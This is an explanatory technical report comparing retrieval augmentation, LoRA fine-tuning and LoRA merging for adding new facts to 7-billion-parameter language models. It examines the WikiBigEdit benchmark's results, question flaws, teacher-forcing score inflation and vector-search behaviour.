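# Retrieval augmentation, LoRA fine-tuning and LoRA merging compared as ways of adding new facts to 7-billion-parameter language models

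## Why models need new facts, and three ways to add them

A language model is a program that continues text. It takes a piece of text, called the *prompt*, computes a probability for every possible next *token*, picks one, appends it and repeats. Tokens are short words, fragments of longer words, and punctuation marks. *Claude Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's documentation page for one of its models, puts a million tokens at roughly 555,000 words, or a little over half a word per token on average. The ratio varies between models because they split text differently.

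The program calculates these probabilities from the prompt using the model's *weights*, or parameters, which are billions of numbers arranged in large tables (matrices). Training runs the model over a huge body of text and adjusts the weights a little at a time to make the token that actually came next more probable. The weights contain no list of facts that someone could correct. If the training text often named Oslo as the capital of Norway, the model knows this fact only in the sense that its weights make "Oslo" a probable continuation of a question about that capital.

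### Why the knowledge stops

A model's weights stop changing when training ends. Developers usually publish a *knowledge cutoff*, the date up to which they expect the model's knowledge to reach. Anthropic defines its "reliable knowledge cutoff" as the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. Even the newest models are already out of date when they are released. Claude Fable 5.1 came out on September 1, 2026 with a cutoff in June, and Anthropic's *Models overview* lists the same month for the models that have followed it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a cutoff of April 30 for a model released in September 2026.

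These dates are approximate. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *FinCutBench*, sorted 9,000 multiple-choice finance questions by the month in which each answer became public, then looked for the month by which a model's accuracy had dropped to its later, lower level. That month was June 2026 for GPT-6 Astra, two months after its official cutoff. They found no official cutoff for the four models they tested from Qwen, a Chinese family with freely available weights, and the smallest, with 4 billion parameters, showed no detectable drop in any month. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) lists Mistral, another open family, among those that publish no cutoff. Without a published cutoff, the release date is the only firm limit on how recent a model's training data can be. Anyone adding facts to such a model should therefore test it on them first, since it may already contain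 some of them.

Training a model again on newer text would update its facts, but the computing required is far out of proportion to the amount of new material. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. Runs of that kind need a large cluster of processors for a sustained period, which *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) describes as within reach of only a few organisations, and more facts would have changed before the run finished. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) introduces WikiBigEdit, a test set of half a million questions on facts that changed or appeared in the public database Wikidata over five months of 2024. The whole set is 6.9 million tokens long, about one two-millionth of the length of Llama 3's training text.

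### The 7-billion class

A 7-billion-parameter model has 7 billion weights. In the usual 16-bit format each weight takes two bytes, so the model occupies about 14 gigabytes and can run on a single graphics processor (GPU) with 24 gigabytes of memory. Training needs far more memory, because the standard procedure stores several more numbers for every weight it adjusts. Li, Zhang and Giannakis cite a rule of thumb of 16 gigabytes per billion parameters, which makes about 112 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model and 128 for an 8-billion one, more than any consumer GPU has. Methods that leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of added weights avoid most of this extra memory use, so an individual can adapt LLaMA-7B on one 24-gigabyte consumer GPU.

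Researchers like this size partly because it keeps training affordable when a study repeats several methods on several models. They also need access to a model's weights to change them. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic offer their main models only as an online service, while Meta, Mistral and others publish theirs for download. Guruprakash and Krithika (2026), in *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*, count the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek series as the bulk of the open-weight models now in use. The 7-billion class is approximate. Thede and colleagues ran their comparison on Llama-2-7b, Mistral-7b, Gemma-7b, xGen-7b and Llama-3-8b, and the last is generally grouped with the others despite having 8 billion parameters. Small laboratories can also train much larger models, since compressing the frozen weights to 4 bits each lets even a 65-billion-parameter model train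 on one 48-gigabyte GPU.

### One new mayor, three methods

Suppose that the town of Varnholt elects Ines Okafor as mayor in place of Tomas Reed, some months after a model's cutoff.

*Retrieval augmentation* (RAG) stores a new fact outside the model, for instance as the question "Who is the mayor of Varnholt?" with the answer "Ines Okafor". When a user asks about the mayor, a search program finds the closest entries in the store and places them in the prompt before the user's question. The model then only needs to repeat the name from the prompt. The weights never change, and deleting the entry removes the fact. The answer depends heavily on the search, however. Guruprakash and Krithika warn that if the search retrieves the wrong passage, such as one about another town's mayor, the model will faithfully quote it.

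*LoRA fine-tuning* stores the fact in trained weights instead. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and attaches an *adapter* made of pairs of small trainable matrices. The product of each pair is added to a frozen weight matrix, and the pairs together often come to 1 or 2 percent of the model's size. Training repeatedly presents the question about Varnholt, measures the probability the model gives to "Ines Okafor", and adjusts the adapter to raise it, alongside all the other facts in the same *batch* (those that changed in one time interval). Afterwards the model can produce the name with nothing extra in the prompt. When the next batch arrives, training continues with the same adapter, and nothing in the procedure prevents adjustments for later facts from making the model forget the mayor's name. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel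 Knowledge* (2026) points out that training on question-answer pairs also teaches the expected form of an answer, so a higher score may not come entirely from new knowledge.

*LoRA merging* begins with the same training but keeps only part of its effect. Thede and colleagues used a *merge weight* of 0.25, so each weight moves a quarter of the distance that training would have moved it, and the next batch starts from the blended model. This doesn't mean the model keeps a quarter of the facts. After blending, the most probable name may still be "Okafor", or it may be "Reed", depending on how strongly training had favoured "Okafor". The smaller change is meant to keep enough of the new material while disturbing less of everything else. "Merging" can also mean combining several adapters into one, such as an adapter for Varnholt's region and one for its neighbour's. The term should not be used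 for the common practice of adding a finished adapter to the weights in full, which saves computation when the model runs but gives the same answers as keeping the adapter separate.

Editing methods were designed for this job. ROME and MEMIT change a few chosen weight matrices, while WISE stores its changes in a side memory and applies them to relevant questions. On Llama-2-7b, Thede and colleagues found that ROME and MEMIT collapsed within a few hundred successive updates, and that WISE fell to the accuracy of the unedited model within 10,000. MEMIT did not collapse when all 10,000 updates were applied at once, but it then scored below the unedited model.

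### New facts and replaced facts

Teaching a model that Okafor is mayor of Varnholt is harder if its training text named Tomas Reed as mayor than if it named no one, because the new fact contradicts what the model has learned. In *In Praise of Stubbornness*, Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2,000 facts and then on 1,000 more. When the additional facts were entirely new, the models retained most of the first 2,000. When they contradicted what the models had learned, the training damaged even unrelated facts, and with LoRA the models also learned the contradicting facts less well. The largest model was GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and the others were much smaller members of the GPT-2 family. All are old, so the size of the damage may not carry over to today's 7-billion-parameter models. The distinction between new and contradicting facts still matters for interpreting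 WikiBigEdit, whose updates include both added and revised facts.

A model can also keep giving the old answer after an update. In *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that had just been given a single new fact with LoRA still gave the outdated answer to 9.8, 6.8 and 3.6 percent of reworded questions on three test sets.

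Something similar happens to models that learned of a change during ordinary training. On July 1, 2025, Vietnam cut its provinces from 63 to 34, and Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *ViAdminShift*, asked 67 models about the result. At least 20 knew of the reform, but 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone for at most 11 percent of plain questions about old addresses. Adding a post-reform date to the question raised the figure, for some models to 100 percent. The models had both maps in their weights but used the older one by default. Retrieval has a similar problem if nobody removes the note about Tomas Reed from the store. When Phan and Nguyen supplied passages from both before and after the reform, small models that had not learned of it gave the outdated answer to 14 to 30 percent of the questions.

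### Recalling a fact and using it

A model that correctly completes "The mayor of Varnholt is" may still fail to name the mayor when the request is worded differently. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, taught a model the capitals of invented countries using only sentences of the form "The capital of X is Y". The model then completed that sentence correctly more than 99 percent of the time, but it never produced the right city when given the same request as a list entry, "- Capital of X:". A second copy of the model was first trained on other capitals in five different wordings, none of them list entries, and then received the same training on the new capitals. It completed 98 percent of the list entries correctly. The first copy had therefore stored the facts but could not retrieve them from an unfamiliar wording. The model had only 410 million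 parameters, but the gap between wordings also appeared in other model families and under LoRA training.

Combining facts is harder still. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B on biomedical facts that the models did not know, such as which gene is active in a given tissue and which drug acts on that gene. The models recalled about 99 percent of the single facts. When a question named only the tissue and asked which drug acts on the gene active there, they were right 12 and 18 percent of the time.

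The way a model is trained on a new fact affects how well it can use and retain that fact. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, wrote invented facts into Qwen3 models one after another, adding each adapter to the weights in full. One fact concerned a metal that melts when it gets cold, and one of the questions was whether a vessel made of it would hold liquid nitrogen. The graders marked every answer twice, once strictly and once with credit for stating the relevant fact. After training on repetitions of a single statement, the lenient score was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than the strict one, so the models could often recite the fact and still get the question wrong. With 24 varied examples per fact, the gap shrank to 3 or 4 points. The models also retained earlier facts better with varied examples. After twenty facts,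 the 4-billion-parameter model answered 46 percent of questions about the first nineteen correctly, against 1 percent with repeated statements. Even with varied examples, more than half of the answers about earlier facts were wrong after only twenty updates, whereas WikiBigEdit has half a million.

A comparison of the three methods therefore has to test whether the model names Ines Okafor when the question uses the same wording as storage or training, and whether it still does when the wording changes. If a second update says where Okafor was born, the comparison should also test whether the model can give the birthplace of Varnholt's mayor without being told her name. It also has to check that the model still names the right mayor of the next town and still answers correctly on facts added a month earlier. The methods also differ in when they need extra computation, which is mostly during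 training for the two LoRA methods and at every answer for retrieval. Results from Llama-3-8B may not hold for Mistral-7b, so both models need to be tested.

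## The test: half a million Wikidata updates and what it found

Wikidata stores each fact as a *triplet* of subject, relation and object, such as (Norway, capital, Oslo), so a program can find changes by comparing two copies of the database. Thede and colleagues used full copies, called snapshots, from February to July 2024, about two a month where available, and compared each with the one before. Triplets that were new or different in the later snapshot formed the changed set, which supplied the updates. They used the remaining triplets, the unchanged set, mainly for evaluation.

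### From triplets to questions

Many of the changed triplets would make bad questions, so Thede and colleagues removed circular ones, names in non-Roman scripts, single characters and overly long phrases (more than five words, for example). They also removed every case in which one subject and relation had several objects, because a question like "Who is her child?" has no single right answer if she has three children.

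That last filter may also have removed many replaced facts. Wikidata often keeps a former mayor alongside the current one, with their dates of office, and a comparison that ignored the dates would find two mayors and drop both. In slides for a May 2025 talk, Thede and colleagues judged that most of the changes in the finished set can count as new facts, because they are recent or very specialised. WikiBigEdit therefore mainly tests adding facts. It gives less evidence about overwriting them, which updating the mayor of Varnholt would require.

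Some facts that are new to Wikidata are not recent. For example, one of the changed triplets is "Podcast, named after, iPod", although the word had been in use for some twenty years. Only 10,409 of the questions, about 2 percent, come with a date. Most of those dates are recent, but many are earlier than the snapshots. Before any updating, the five models' accuracy was about the same for facts dated anywhere between 1800 and 2022, and clearly lower for facts from 2023 and 2024. Accuracy was also lower for names that are rare in a large public collection of training text. Thede and colleagues tried Wikipedia page views as a second measure of obscurity, but these had no consistent relation to accuracy.

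Two OpenAI models wrote the questions. GPT-3.5 received a triplet, a description of the relation and a few worked examples, and had to write a question whose only correct answer was the exact text of the object. GPT-4o-mini wrote the reworded and two-hop versions. A final filter checked that each question mentioned its subject and relation without revealing the answer.

The result is 506,035 question-answer pairs in eight batches. The batches differ in size because the snapshots were not equally spaced. The first, for February 1 to 20, has 26,790 pairs, and the one for April has 121,754. April and May together account for 44 percent of the pairs. The batches also differ in topic. The one for early June contains an unusual number of facts about solar eclipses, presumably because someone entered them in bulk. A method's score can therefore change between batches for reasons unrelated to the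 number of earlier updates.

### One fact in five forms

The podcast fact appears in the main figure of the study, where Thede and colleagues turn it into all five question types.

| Type | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Update | What device is the podcast named after? | iPod |
| Paraphrase | After what device is the podcast named? | iPod |
| Persona | Upon which instrument does the nomenclature of the podcast find its origin? | iPod |
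| Two-hop | Who is the manufacturer of the entity after which the podcast is named? | Apple |
| Locality | Who or what was Iocaste named after? | Jocasta |

Only the update question and its answer go into the retrieval store or the training data. The other four questions are for testing. A *paraphrase question* rewords the update question plainly. For a *persona question*, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the update question in the voice of a character chosen at random from five: a noir detective, a friendly conversationalist, a pirate, an ancient philosopher or a caveman. The wording can be very different from the original, as in "Who be the scallywag penning the tales of the modern pentathlon, eh?"

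A *two-hop question* links two triplets through a shared entity that the question doesn't name, here the iPod. Both triplets come from the changed set, so the model has received both facts before it is asked the question. According to Thede and colleagues, only about 3.9 percent of the updates in a batch can be chained like this, or roughly 20,000 of the half million. With so few questions, two-hop scores vary more between batches. For the untouched models, the standard deviation is 6 to 8 percentage points, compared with 2 to 3 for update questions.

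A *locality question* has a similar subject and the same kind of relation as the updated fact, but a different object. For example, learning what podcasts are named after should not change a model's answer about what Iocaste, a moon of Jupiter, is named after.

Automatic writing on this scale produces faulty questions. Three of the six facts that the figure and the slides show in full have one:

- The answer to "Who is the author of the modern pentathlon?" is Stasys Saparnis. The database entry probably concerns a book with that title, since the matching locality question asks for the author of a novel. The paraphrase became "Who created the modern pentathlon?", and a model that gives the usual answer, Pierre de Coubertin, loses the point.
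- Clay Paky is a subsidiary of the camera maker Arri. The two-hop question refers to "the parent company of the subsidiary Arri", which reverses the relation.
- The caveman version of a question about a politician's parliamentary group is "What group Bart Somers belong to?" His party would be a fair reply.

Six examples are too few to estimate an error rate, but the faults affect some question types more than others. A badly worded update question does not hurt the score of a method that has stored or memorised the same wording. The faults lower scores when the wording changes, so the test itself causes some of the drop from update questions to paraphrase and persona questions.

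### The average scores

Thede and colleagues updated each of the five models with one batch after another. After each batch, they scored the model on that batch's five sets of questions. They tracked forgetting of earlier batches separately. The table below shows their results in percent, averaged equally across the five models. Each model's result is an average over its batches, in which larger batches count for more.

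| | Update | Paraphrase | Persona | Two-hop | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before updating | 45.4 | 43.3 | 37.7 | 40.1 | 45.0 |
| Retrieval augmentation | 97.1 | 84.3 | 72.6 | 48.6 | 54.1 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 52.8 | 47.2 | 39.2 | 36.7 | 37.7 |
| LoRA merging | 63.3 | 58.3 | 53.2 | 47.4 | 55.7 |

Retrieval is far ahead when the store contains the answer and the question resembles the stored one. Its lead shrinks as the wording changes, with gains of 51.7 points on update questions, 41.1 on paraphrases and 34.9 on persona questions. Merging adds much less, but its gains barely depend on the wording (17.9, 15.0 and 15.5 points). On two-hop questions, the two methods score about the same, and neither is far above the untouched model.

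LoRA fine-tuning without merging scores surprisingly low on the updated facts, given that the models had just trained on them. This is partly because one model, Mistral-7b, broke down when fine-tuned this way. Excluding Mistral, the average update score is 58.7, still lower than with merging. Fine-tuning also lowered the average scores on two-hop and locality questions.

The text of the study gives retrieval's accuracy as 78.64 percent on paraphrases and 66.16 percent on persona questions, but the averages in its table of detailed results are 84.3 and 72.6. Counting every batch equally, whatever its size, would not explain the difference. Retrieval's persona scores have a standard deviation of less than 3 points between batches, so reweighting could move the average by one or two points but not by six. The lower figures may describe a later stage, when the store had filled up and accuracy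 on older batches had declined. That would fit the surrounding discussion, which is about this decline. Both pairs of figures come from the March 2025 preprint. The abstract of the conference version, *WikiBigEdit* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025), gives no accuracies. The table is the better basis for comparison because it covers all methods and models in the same way.

Specialised editing methods came last. Averaged over models and batches, retrieval was nearly three times as accurate on update questions. The editors tested were ROME, its refinement R-ROME, MEMIT and WISE, and newer ones keep working through more edits. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, studied two of these, UltraEdit and RLEdit, which rescale each edit using running averages over all the edits so far. They applied 20,000 edits in 200 steps to an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model. Later edits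 worked better when they followed the earlier ones than when the sequence started halfway. Without the rescaling, performance collapsed. Twenty thousand edits is only 4 percent of WikiBigEdit, but the early collapse of ROME and MEMIT no longer represents editing methods as a whole.

### What counts as a correct answer

An accuracy of 45 percent is suspiciously high for 7-billion-parameter models that have received no updates, on questions such as who Lady Zhurong's sibling is. Thede and colleagues also say that the models they studied left 82 percent of the updates unsolved, which would mean they solved only 18 percent. Reconciling the 45 and 18 percent figures requires looking at how programs score answers, for which three rules are common.

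In *exact match* scoring, the model writes its answer freely and gets one point if the text is the same as the reference answer, usually after ignoring capitals and punctuation. This takes little compute, but it is strict and can unfairly reject correct answers, such as "Apple Inc." when the reference is "Apple".

*Token accuracy under teacher forcing* is the share of tokens in the reference answer that the model predicts correctly when given the question and the correct preceding tokens. At each step, the program checks whether the model's most probable next token matches the reference token. It then adds the reference token to the prompt, even if the model chose a different one, so the model never writes an answer of its own.

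With a *model as judge*, a second language model reads the question, the reference answer and the free answer, and decides whether the free answer is right. This method can accept correct answers worded differently from the reference, but it requires an extra model call for every answer, and the judge makes mistakes.

Teacher forcing gives credit for plainly wrong answers. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, illustrate this with the question of who wrote the song "If I Were a Boy". The correct answer is "BC Jean and Toby Gad", which is five tokens if each word counts as one. The model's first choice is "Beyoncé", which is wrong. The program replaces it with "BC", and the model correctly continues with "Jean". It then chooses "is" instead of "and", receives the correct word, and correctly completes "Toby" and "Gad". The score is three out of five. Without these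 corrections, the same model answers that Beyoncé is the writer and scores zero.

There is indirect but fairly strong evidence that WikiBigEdit's scores include partial credit of this kind. Thede and colleagues built their experiments on EasyEdit, an open-source toolkit for editing methods. ZJUNLP's *Evaluate*, which documents the toolkit's scoring functions, describes finding the most probable token at each position, comparing it with the true answer and averaging the results. Code that ZJUPeng posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face does the same, returning the mean share of matching tokens. According to EasyEdit's release notes, token-level teacher forcing was the toolkit's original evaluation method, and a stricter alternative was added on March 4, 2025, three days before the date on the WikiBigEdit preprint.

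The arithmetic fits as well. If the untouched models get 18 percent of the answers completely right, they must get about a third of the tokens right in the other 82 percent to average 45.4. That is easy under teacher forcing. For example, one update question asks which high-speed railway provides a connecting service at Gyeongju Station, and the answer is "Gyeongbu High-speed Railway". Once the program has supplied "Gyeongbu", the rest follows from the question.

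"Unsolved" could also mean that at least one of the five models failed. In that case, the 82 percent figure implies that all five solved the other 18 percent, and an average of 45 would be possible even under exact match. But small models would then have to know nearly half of a set made up largely of recent and obscure facts, so partial credit is the more believable explanation.

The study's locality scores must be ordinary accuracy against the correct answer, so they can rise as well as fall after an update. The toolkit's standard locality measure instead compares the model's output before and after the update, whether or not either is correct. An untouched model would score 100 on that measure because its output doesn't change, but the study reports about 45 for it.

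Because wrong answers earn partial credit, the scores in the table of averages are higher than the percentage of questions a model answers completely right. If wrong answers always got a third of their tokens right, merging's 63.3 would correspond to about 45 percent completely right answers, fine-tuning's 52.8 to about 29 percent and retrieval's 97.1 to about 96 percent. The real conversion is unknown, because training probably also changes how many tokens a wrong answer gets right. Still, partial credit can make differences between methods look smaller than they are, because it raises the bottom of the scale. It also distorts comparisons between models, because a model that splits a name into more tokens has more chances to get easy tokens right. A model's score is therefore best compared with its own score before updating.

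### How far teacher forcing inflates results

Yang and colleagues measured the inflation directly. They collected 19,249 questions from three established question-answering datasets into a test set called QAEdit, and used only those that the unedited model got wrong. They applied six editing methods to Llama-2-7b-chat, editing one fact at a time and restarting from the original model for each. Under the usual scoring, the methods succeeded on 96.8 percent of the facts on average. The average fell to 38.5 percent when the model received an ordinary instruction with the question, wrote its answer freely and stopped where it normally would, and a judge model marked the result.

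They then changed one part of the scoring at a time on Llama-3-8b. Letting the model continue from its own tokens, without correction, lowered scores only slightly as long as the question had the same form as in training. MEMIT, for example, fell from 96.5 to 92.9 percent. With an instruction in front of the question, the same change lowered MEMIT's score from 90.7 to 78.6 percent.

Teacher forcing also reveals the length of the answer, because scoring stops after the last correct token. Removing this help caused the biggest losses. Without an instruction, the judge's score for MEMIT fell from 88.6 to 46.1 percent when the model had to stop by itself, and the score for a simple fine-tuning method called FT-M fell from 100 to 20.2. The models would give the right name and then repeat it or add something false. One edited model correctly gave "April 1st" as the day when April Fools' Day ends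 at noon, then added that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. Replacing token matching with the judge, with everything else equal, changed scores by only a few points.

The usual scoring inflated some methods' results much more than others'. On Llama-2-7b-chat, WISE beat ROME under the usual scoring, 99.8 to 95.5 percent, but lost to it under the realistic scoring, 21.6 to 58.5 percent. Lenient scoring can therefore change how methods rank. When Yang and colleagues applied 1,000 edits in a row to three models, average success under realistic scoring was about 9 percent. FT-M did best by a wide margin, with 40.5 percent. This agrees with WikiBigEdit on one point, that plain fine-tuning withstands long sequences of edits better than most methods designed for editing.

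None of their tests included retrieval or LoRA merging, so they don't show how much the WikiBigEdit averages are inflated. Retrieval's 34-point lead over merging on update questions is probably too large to come from scoring alone. The 1.2-point difference between the two methods on two-hop questions is too small to rely on.

Researchers can avoid most of the trouble by having the model write its answers freely, with the same instruction a user would give, and stop at an end marker or a line break. Exact match can then settle the clear cases with little computation, and a judge model, or a person reading a sample, can decide the rest. Token accuracy is still a quick sign during training that the model is learning something, but it should not be the reported result.

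### Gains on questions that received no update

The average score on locality questions also rose unexpectedly, from 45.0 to 54.1 with retrieval and 55.7 with merging. Neither method is supposed to supply the answers to these questions, so an update that affected only the intended facts would have left the score unchanged.

The likely cause is the form of the answers. Asked what Iocaste was named after, an unmodified model may begin with "Iocaste was named" or "It". Teacher forcing then counts the first token as wrong, even if the model could have given the right name, and in an answer of two or three tokens the first is a large share of the score. Retrieval puts two stored questions with short, bare answers before the new question, and the model copies the pattern and begins with the name. Merging teaches the model the same pattern by training it on tens of thousands of such answers in every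 batch.

Update questions have the same form, so they should benefit from the same habit. They also start from almost the same score (45.4 against 45.0), so the locality questions are a reasonable control group. Subtracting the rise on locality questions from the other gains gives a first estimate, in percentage points, of how much is due to the new facts.

| | Locality rise | Update gain, before and after subtraction | Paraphrase | Persona | Two-hop |
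|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval augmentation | 9.1 | 51.7 → 42.6 | 41.1 → 32.0 | 34.9 → 25.8 | 8.5 → −0.6 |
| LoRA merging | 10.7 | 17.9 → 7.2 | 15.0 → 4.3 | 15.5 → 4.8 | 7.3 → −3.4 |

Retrieval keeps most of its gain while merging loses more than half, and retrieval's advantage over merging on update questions grows from about three times to about six times. The two-hop gains disappear for both methods, so the table of averages is not good evidence that either helps a model combine new facts.

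The correction is rough because the change in locality score is a net figure, combining what the model gained from learning the form of the answers with any harm the update did to its other knowledge. LoRA fine-tuning's locality score fell by 7.3 points, so subtracting the change would raise its update gain from 7.4 to 14.7, counting the damage as new knowledge. If merging also did some hidden harm, learning the form of the answers added more than 10.7 points, and the true gain in knowledge is smaller than 7.2.

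Other errors push the opposite way. Locality questions are designed to resemble the updates in subject and relation. A model that has just trained on many politicians and their parliamentary groups learns what such groups tend to be called, which can be enough to get some answer tokens right and earn partial credit. The subtraction removes this gain, although it reflects real learning, just not of the fact in question. Thede and colleagues also describe drawing the locality set from both the unchanged and the changed triplets, so some locality answers may have been among the updates.

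Retrieval also helps the two kinds of question differently. The prompt for an update question contains that question and its answer. The prompt for the Iocaste question contains answers about other subjects, perhaps "iPod", which show the right form but may also lead the model to give a wrong name. Two-hop and persona questions differ from locality questions in still more ways, so their corrected figures are less reliable than those for update questions.

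A new experiment could easily include a cleaner control. Experimenters could randomly select a thousand of the new facts, on subjects that appear nowhere else in the batch, and leave them out of the training data and the retrieval store. They would test the model on these facts before and after the update. The omitted facts would have the same source, form and difficulty as the included ones, so any rise in the model's score on them would reflect the form of the answers or general familiarity with the topic. Subtracting that rise from the rise on the included facts would give the improvement that came from being given the facts.

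## Retrieving new facts at question time

Retrieval augmentation uses a second, much smaller neural network, the *embedding model*, to find the stored facts relevant to a question. The embedding model turns a piece of text into a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers). It is trained to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions.

### The procedure

Thede and colleagues used the following steps for WikiBigEdit:

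1. Run each new question through the embedding model and save the question, its answer and the vector together as one entry. The vector represents only the question.
2. Build an index, a data structure that finds nearby vectors quickly.
3. When a user asks something, run that question through the same embedding model.
4. Rank the entries by the cosine similarity between their vectors and the new one, and keep the top *k*.
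5. Put the *k* stored questions and answers in the prompt, followed by the user's question.
6. Let the language model continue the text.

Their embedding model was all-mpnet-base-v2, which produces 768 numbers per text. They searched with a program called Annoy and set *k* to 2.

Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors *u* and *v* agree:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂ + … + *u*ₙ*v*ₙ) / (|*u*| × |*v*|)

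Here |*u*| is the length of *u*, the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

Suppose the store holds three facts, each with a vector of three numbers instead of 768. A user asks "Who runs Varnholt?", and the embedding model turns the question into (3, 6, 2).

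| Stored question | Answer | Vector | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the mayor of Varnholt? | Ines Okafor | (2, 2, 1) | 20/21 = 0.95 |
| Which river flows through Varnholt? | Orre | (1, 2, 2) | 19/21 = 0.90 |
| Who is the mayor of Elmsee? | Karl Brandt | (2, 1, 2) | 16/21 = 0.76 |

The user's vector has length 7 and each stored vector has length 3. For the first entry, the numerator is 3×2 + 6×2 + 2×1 = 20 and the denominator is 7×3 = 21. With *k* = 2, the prompt contains the entries about the mayor and the river, and the model has to use the right one.

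The same question in pirate speak might get the vector (2, 6, 3). The river entry would then score 0.95 and the mayor entry 0.90, so the model would receive only the river entry with *k* = 1 but both entries with *k* = 2.

### What to store and how to search it

Question-answer pairs suit a store of single facts. WikiBigEdit's pairs average about 14 tokens, so they add little to the prompt. But someone has to write the questions, and a pair is easiest to find when the user's question asks about the fact from the same direction as the stored one. "Which town did Ines Okafor win?" may not closely match "Who is the mayor of Varnholt?" Documents such as news reports don't need this preparation, and they often include dates and background. But they take up more of the prompt, and a single vector represents a long passage poorly, so they are usually split into short pieces first.

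The choice of embedding model makes a moderate difference to accuracy. He, Song and Sun (2025), in *Knowledge Updating?*, tested three embedding models on 1,301 invented facts, with three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. With Contriever-msmarco, which had extra training on web search queries, the language models correctly answered 79 to 88 percent of questions in the original wording. With the same embedding model without that training, they answered 73 to 82 percent correctly. On paraphrased questions, the difference was only about one percentage point. Changing the embedding model later requires recomputing every stored vector, because vectors from different models are not comparable.

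An older method, BM25, compares the words themselves and gives rare words more weight. In *As We May Search* (2026), vector search found better results than BM25 on 200 web queries at every collection size. A hybrid of the two may still be worth trying for new facts, because BM25 gives more weight to rare names like Varnholt, and even the pirate versions of WikiBigEdit's questions are supposed to keep the names.

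Annoy speeds up the search by comparing the question with only some of the entries. PyPI's *Annoy* page explains that the program picks two stored vectors at random, divides the space halfway between them, and repeats this to build a tree. It then follows the divisions to a small group of vectors that are likely to be close to the question's. Since a division can separate two vectors that are close together, Annoy builds several trees with different random divisions. Building more trees makes the search more accurate but enlarges the index, and inspecting more of each tree also improves accuracy but takes longer. Thede and colleagues describe Annoy as searching HNSW graphs, which are a different kind of index, so anyone repeating their experiment should follow the program's documentation.

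Annoy cannot add entries to a finished index, so each new batch of facts requires a rebuild or a second index that the program searches alongside the first. Exact search is also practical at WikiBigEdit's size. In *As We May Search*, comparing a query with all one million vectors took a median of 41 milliseconds on an Apple M1 processor. An exact search also makes it easy to check an approximate one by counting how often the two return the same entries for a few thousand questions.

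### How many entries to retrieve

Thede and colleagues tested values of *k* from 1 to 100. Paraphrase scores rose the most as *k* increased, because a larger selection is more likely to include the right entry. Persona and two-hop scores also rose, while update scores stayed flat. A forward pass (one run of the model over its input) took three times as long with *k* = 100 as with *k* = 1. They chose *k* = 2 for the main experiment because a two-hop question needs two facts and a small *k* keeps the prompt short.

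This test used samples of 5,000 updates per batch, so the store never held more than 40,000 entries, about 8 percent of the full set. In the full store, more entries can rank above the right one, so a larger *k* might help more than it did in this test.

Locality scores also rose slightly with *k*. Thede and colleagues interpret this as less spillover from the updates, but the scores could also have risen because the model learns from the stored answers to reply with a bare name, and a hundred entries give it a hundred examples.

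Retrieving more entries also adds more irrelevant text, and how well a model handles it varies. A study by He and colleagues tested 1, 3, 5 and 10 entries with a method in which the language model chooses among them. For Llama-2, one entry worked best on one set of facts. On the other set, five gave the best overall result but clearly lowered accuracy on questions that the updates should not affect. He and colleagues recommend three or five entries as a compromise. Five pairs of the length found in WikiBigEdit total about 70 tokens, so they add little computation.

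### Why 97 percent is close to a lookup

Retrieval averaged 97.1 percent on update questions, but this is weak evidence of how well it would serve a user, because each test question is identical to a stored question. The two have the same vector and a similarity of exactly 1, which a differently worded entry is unlikely to match, however large the store becomes. The prompt then contains the question, its answer, and the question again, so the model only has to copy the answer.

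The five models scored between 95.1 percent (Gemma-7b) and 99.3 percent (Mistral-7b). They all used the same stored facts and search method, so they probably lost points mostly by failing to copy the answer exactly.

Users rarely repeat a stored question word for word, so retrieval's paraphrase and persona scores, 84.3 and 72.6 percent, are the fairer basis for comparison with LoRA fine-tuning and merging. These scores don't distinguish between searches that miss the right entry and wrong answers the model gives with the entry in its prompt. A new experiment can separate the two by recording, for every reworded question, whether the original entry was among the top *k*. A better embedding model or a larger *k* may help when the entry was missing, while wrong answers given with the entry present call for changes to the prompt or the language model.

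### Why older facts become harder to find

Retrieval can become less accurate on older facts as new ones are added, even though it deletes nothing. After adding each batch of facts, Thede and colleagues retested the models on earlier batches. Accuracy held steady on the original update questions but fell on paraphrase and persona questions with each large addition.

In the Varnholt example, suppose that a later batch adds "Who is the town clerk of Varnholt?" with the vector (4, 7, 4) and "Who chairs Varnholt's council?" with (6, 9, 2). Their similarities to "Who runs Varnholt?" are 0.98 and 0.99, so they take the top two places and the mayor's entry is left out of the prompt. For the exact question "Who is the mayor of Varnholt?", the mayor's entry still ranks first, with a similarity of 1 against 0.96 and 0.97 for the new entries.

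This problem affects vector search in general. *The Curse of Dense Low-Dimensional Information Retrieval for Large Index Sizes* (2020) proves that false matches become more likely as an index grows, and shows that they also increase when the vectors have fewer dimensions. The measured error rates were far above the proven minimum, which suggests that embedding models use only a small part of the available space. Some searches returned strings of random letters. A method that works well on a small store may therefore do badly on a large one.

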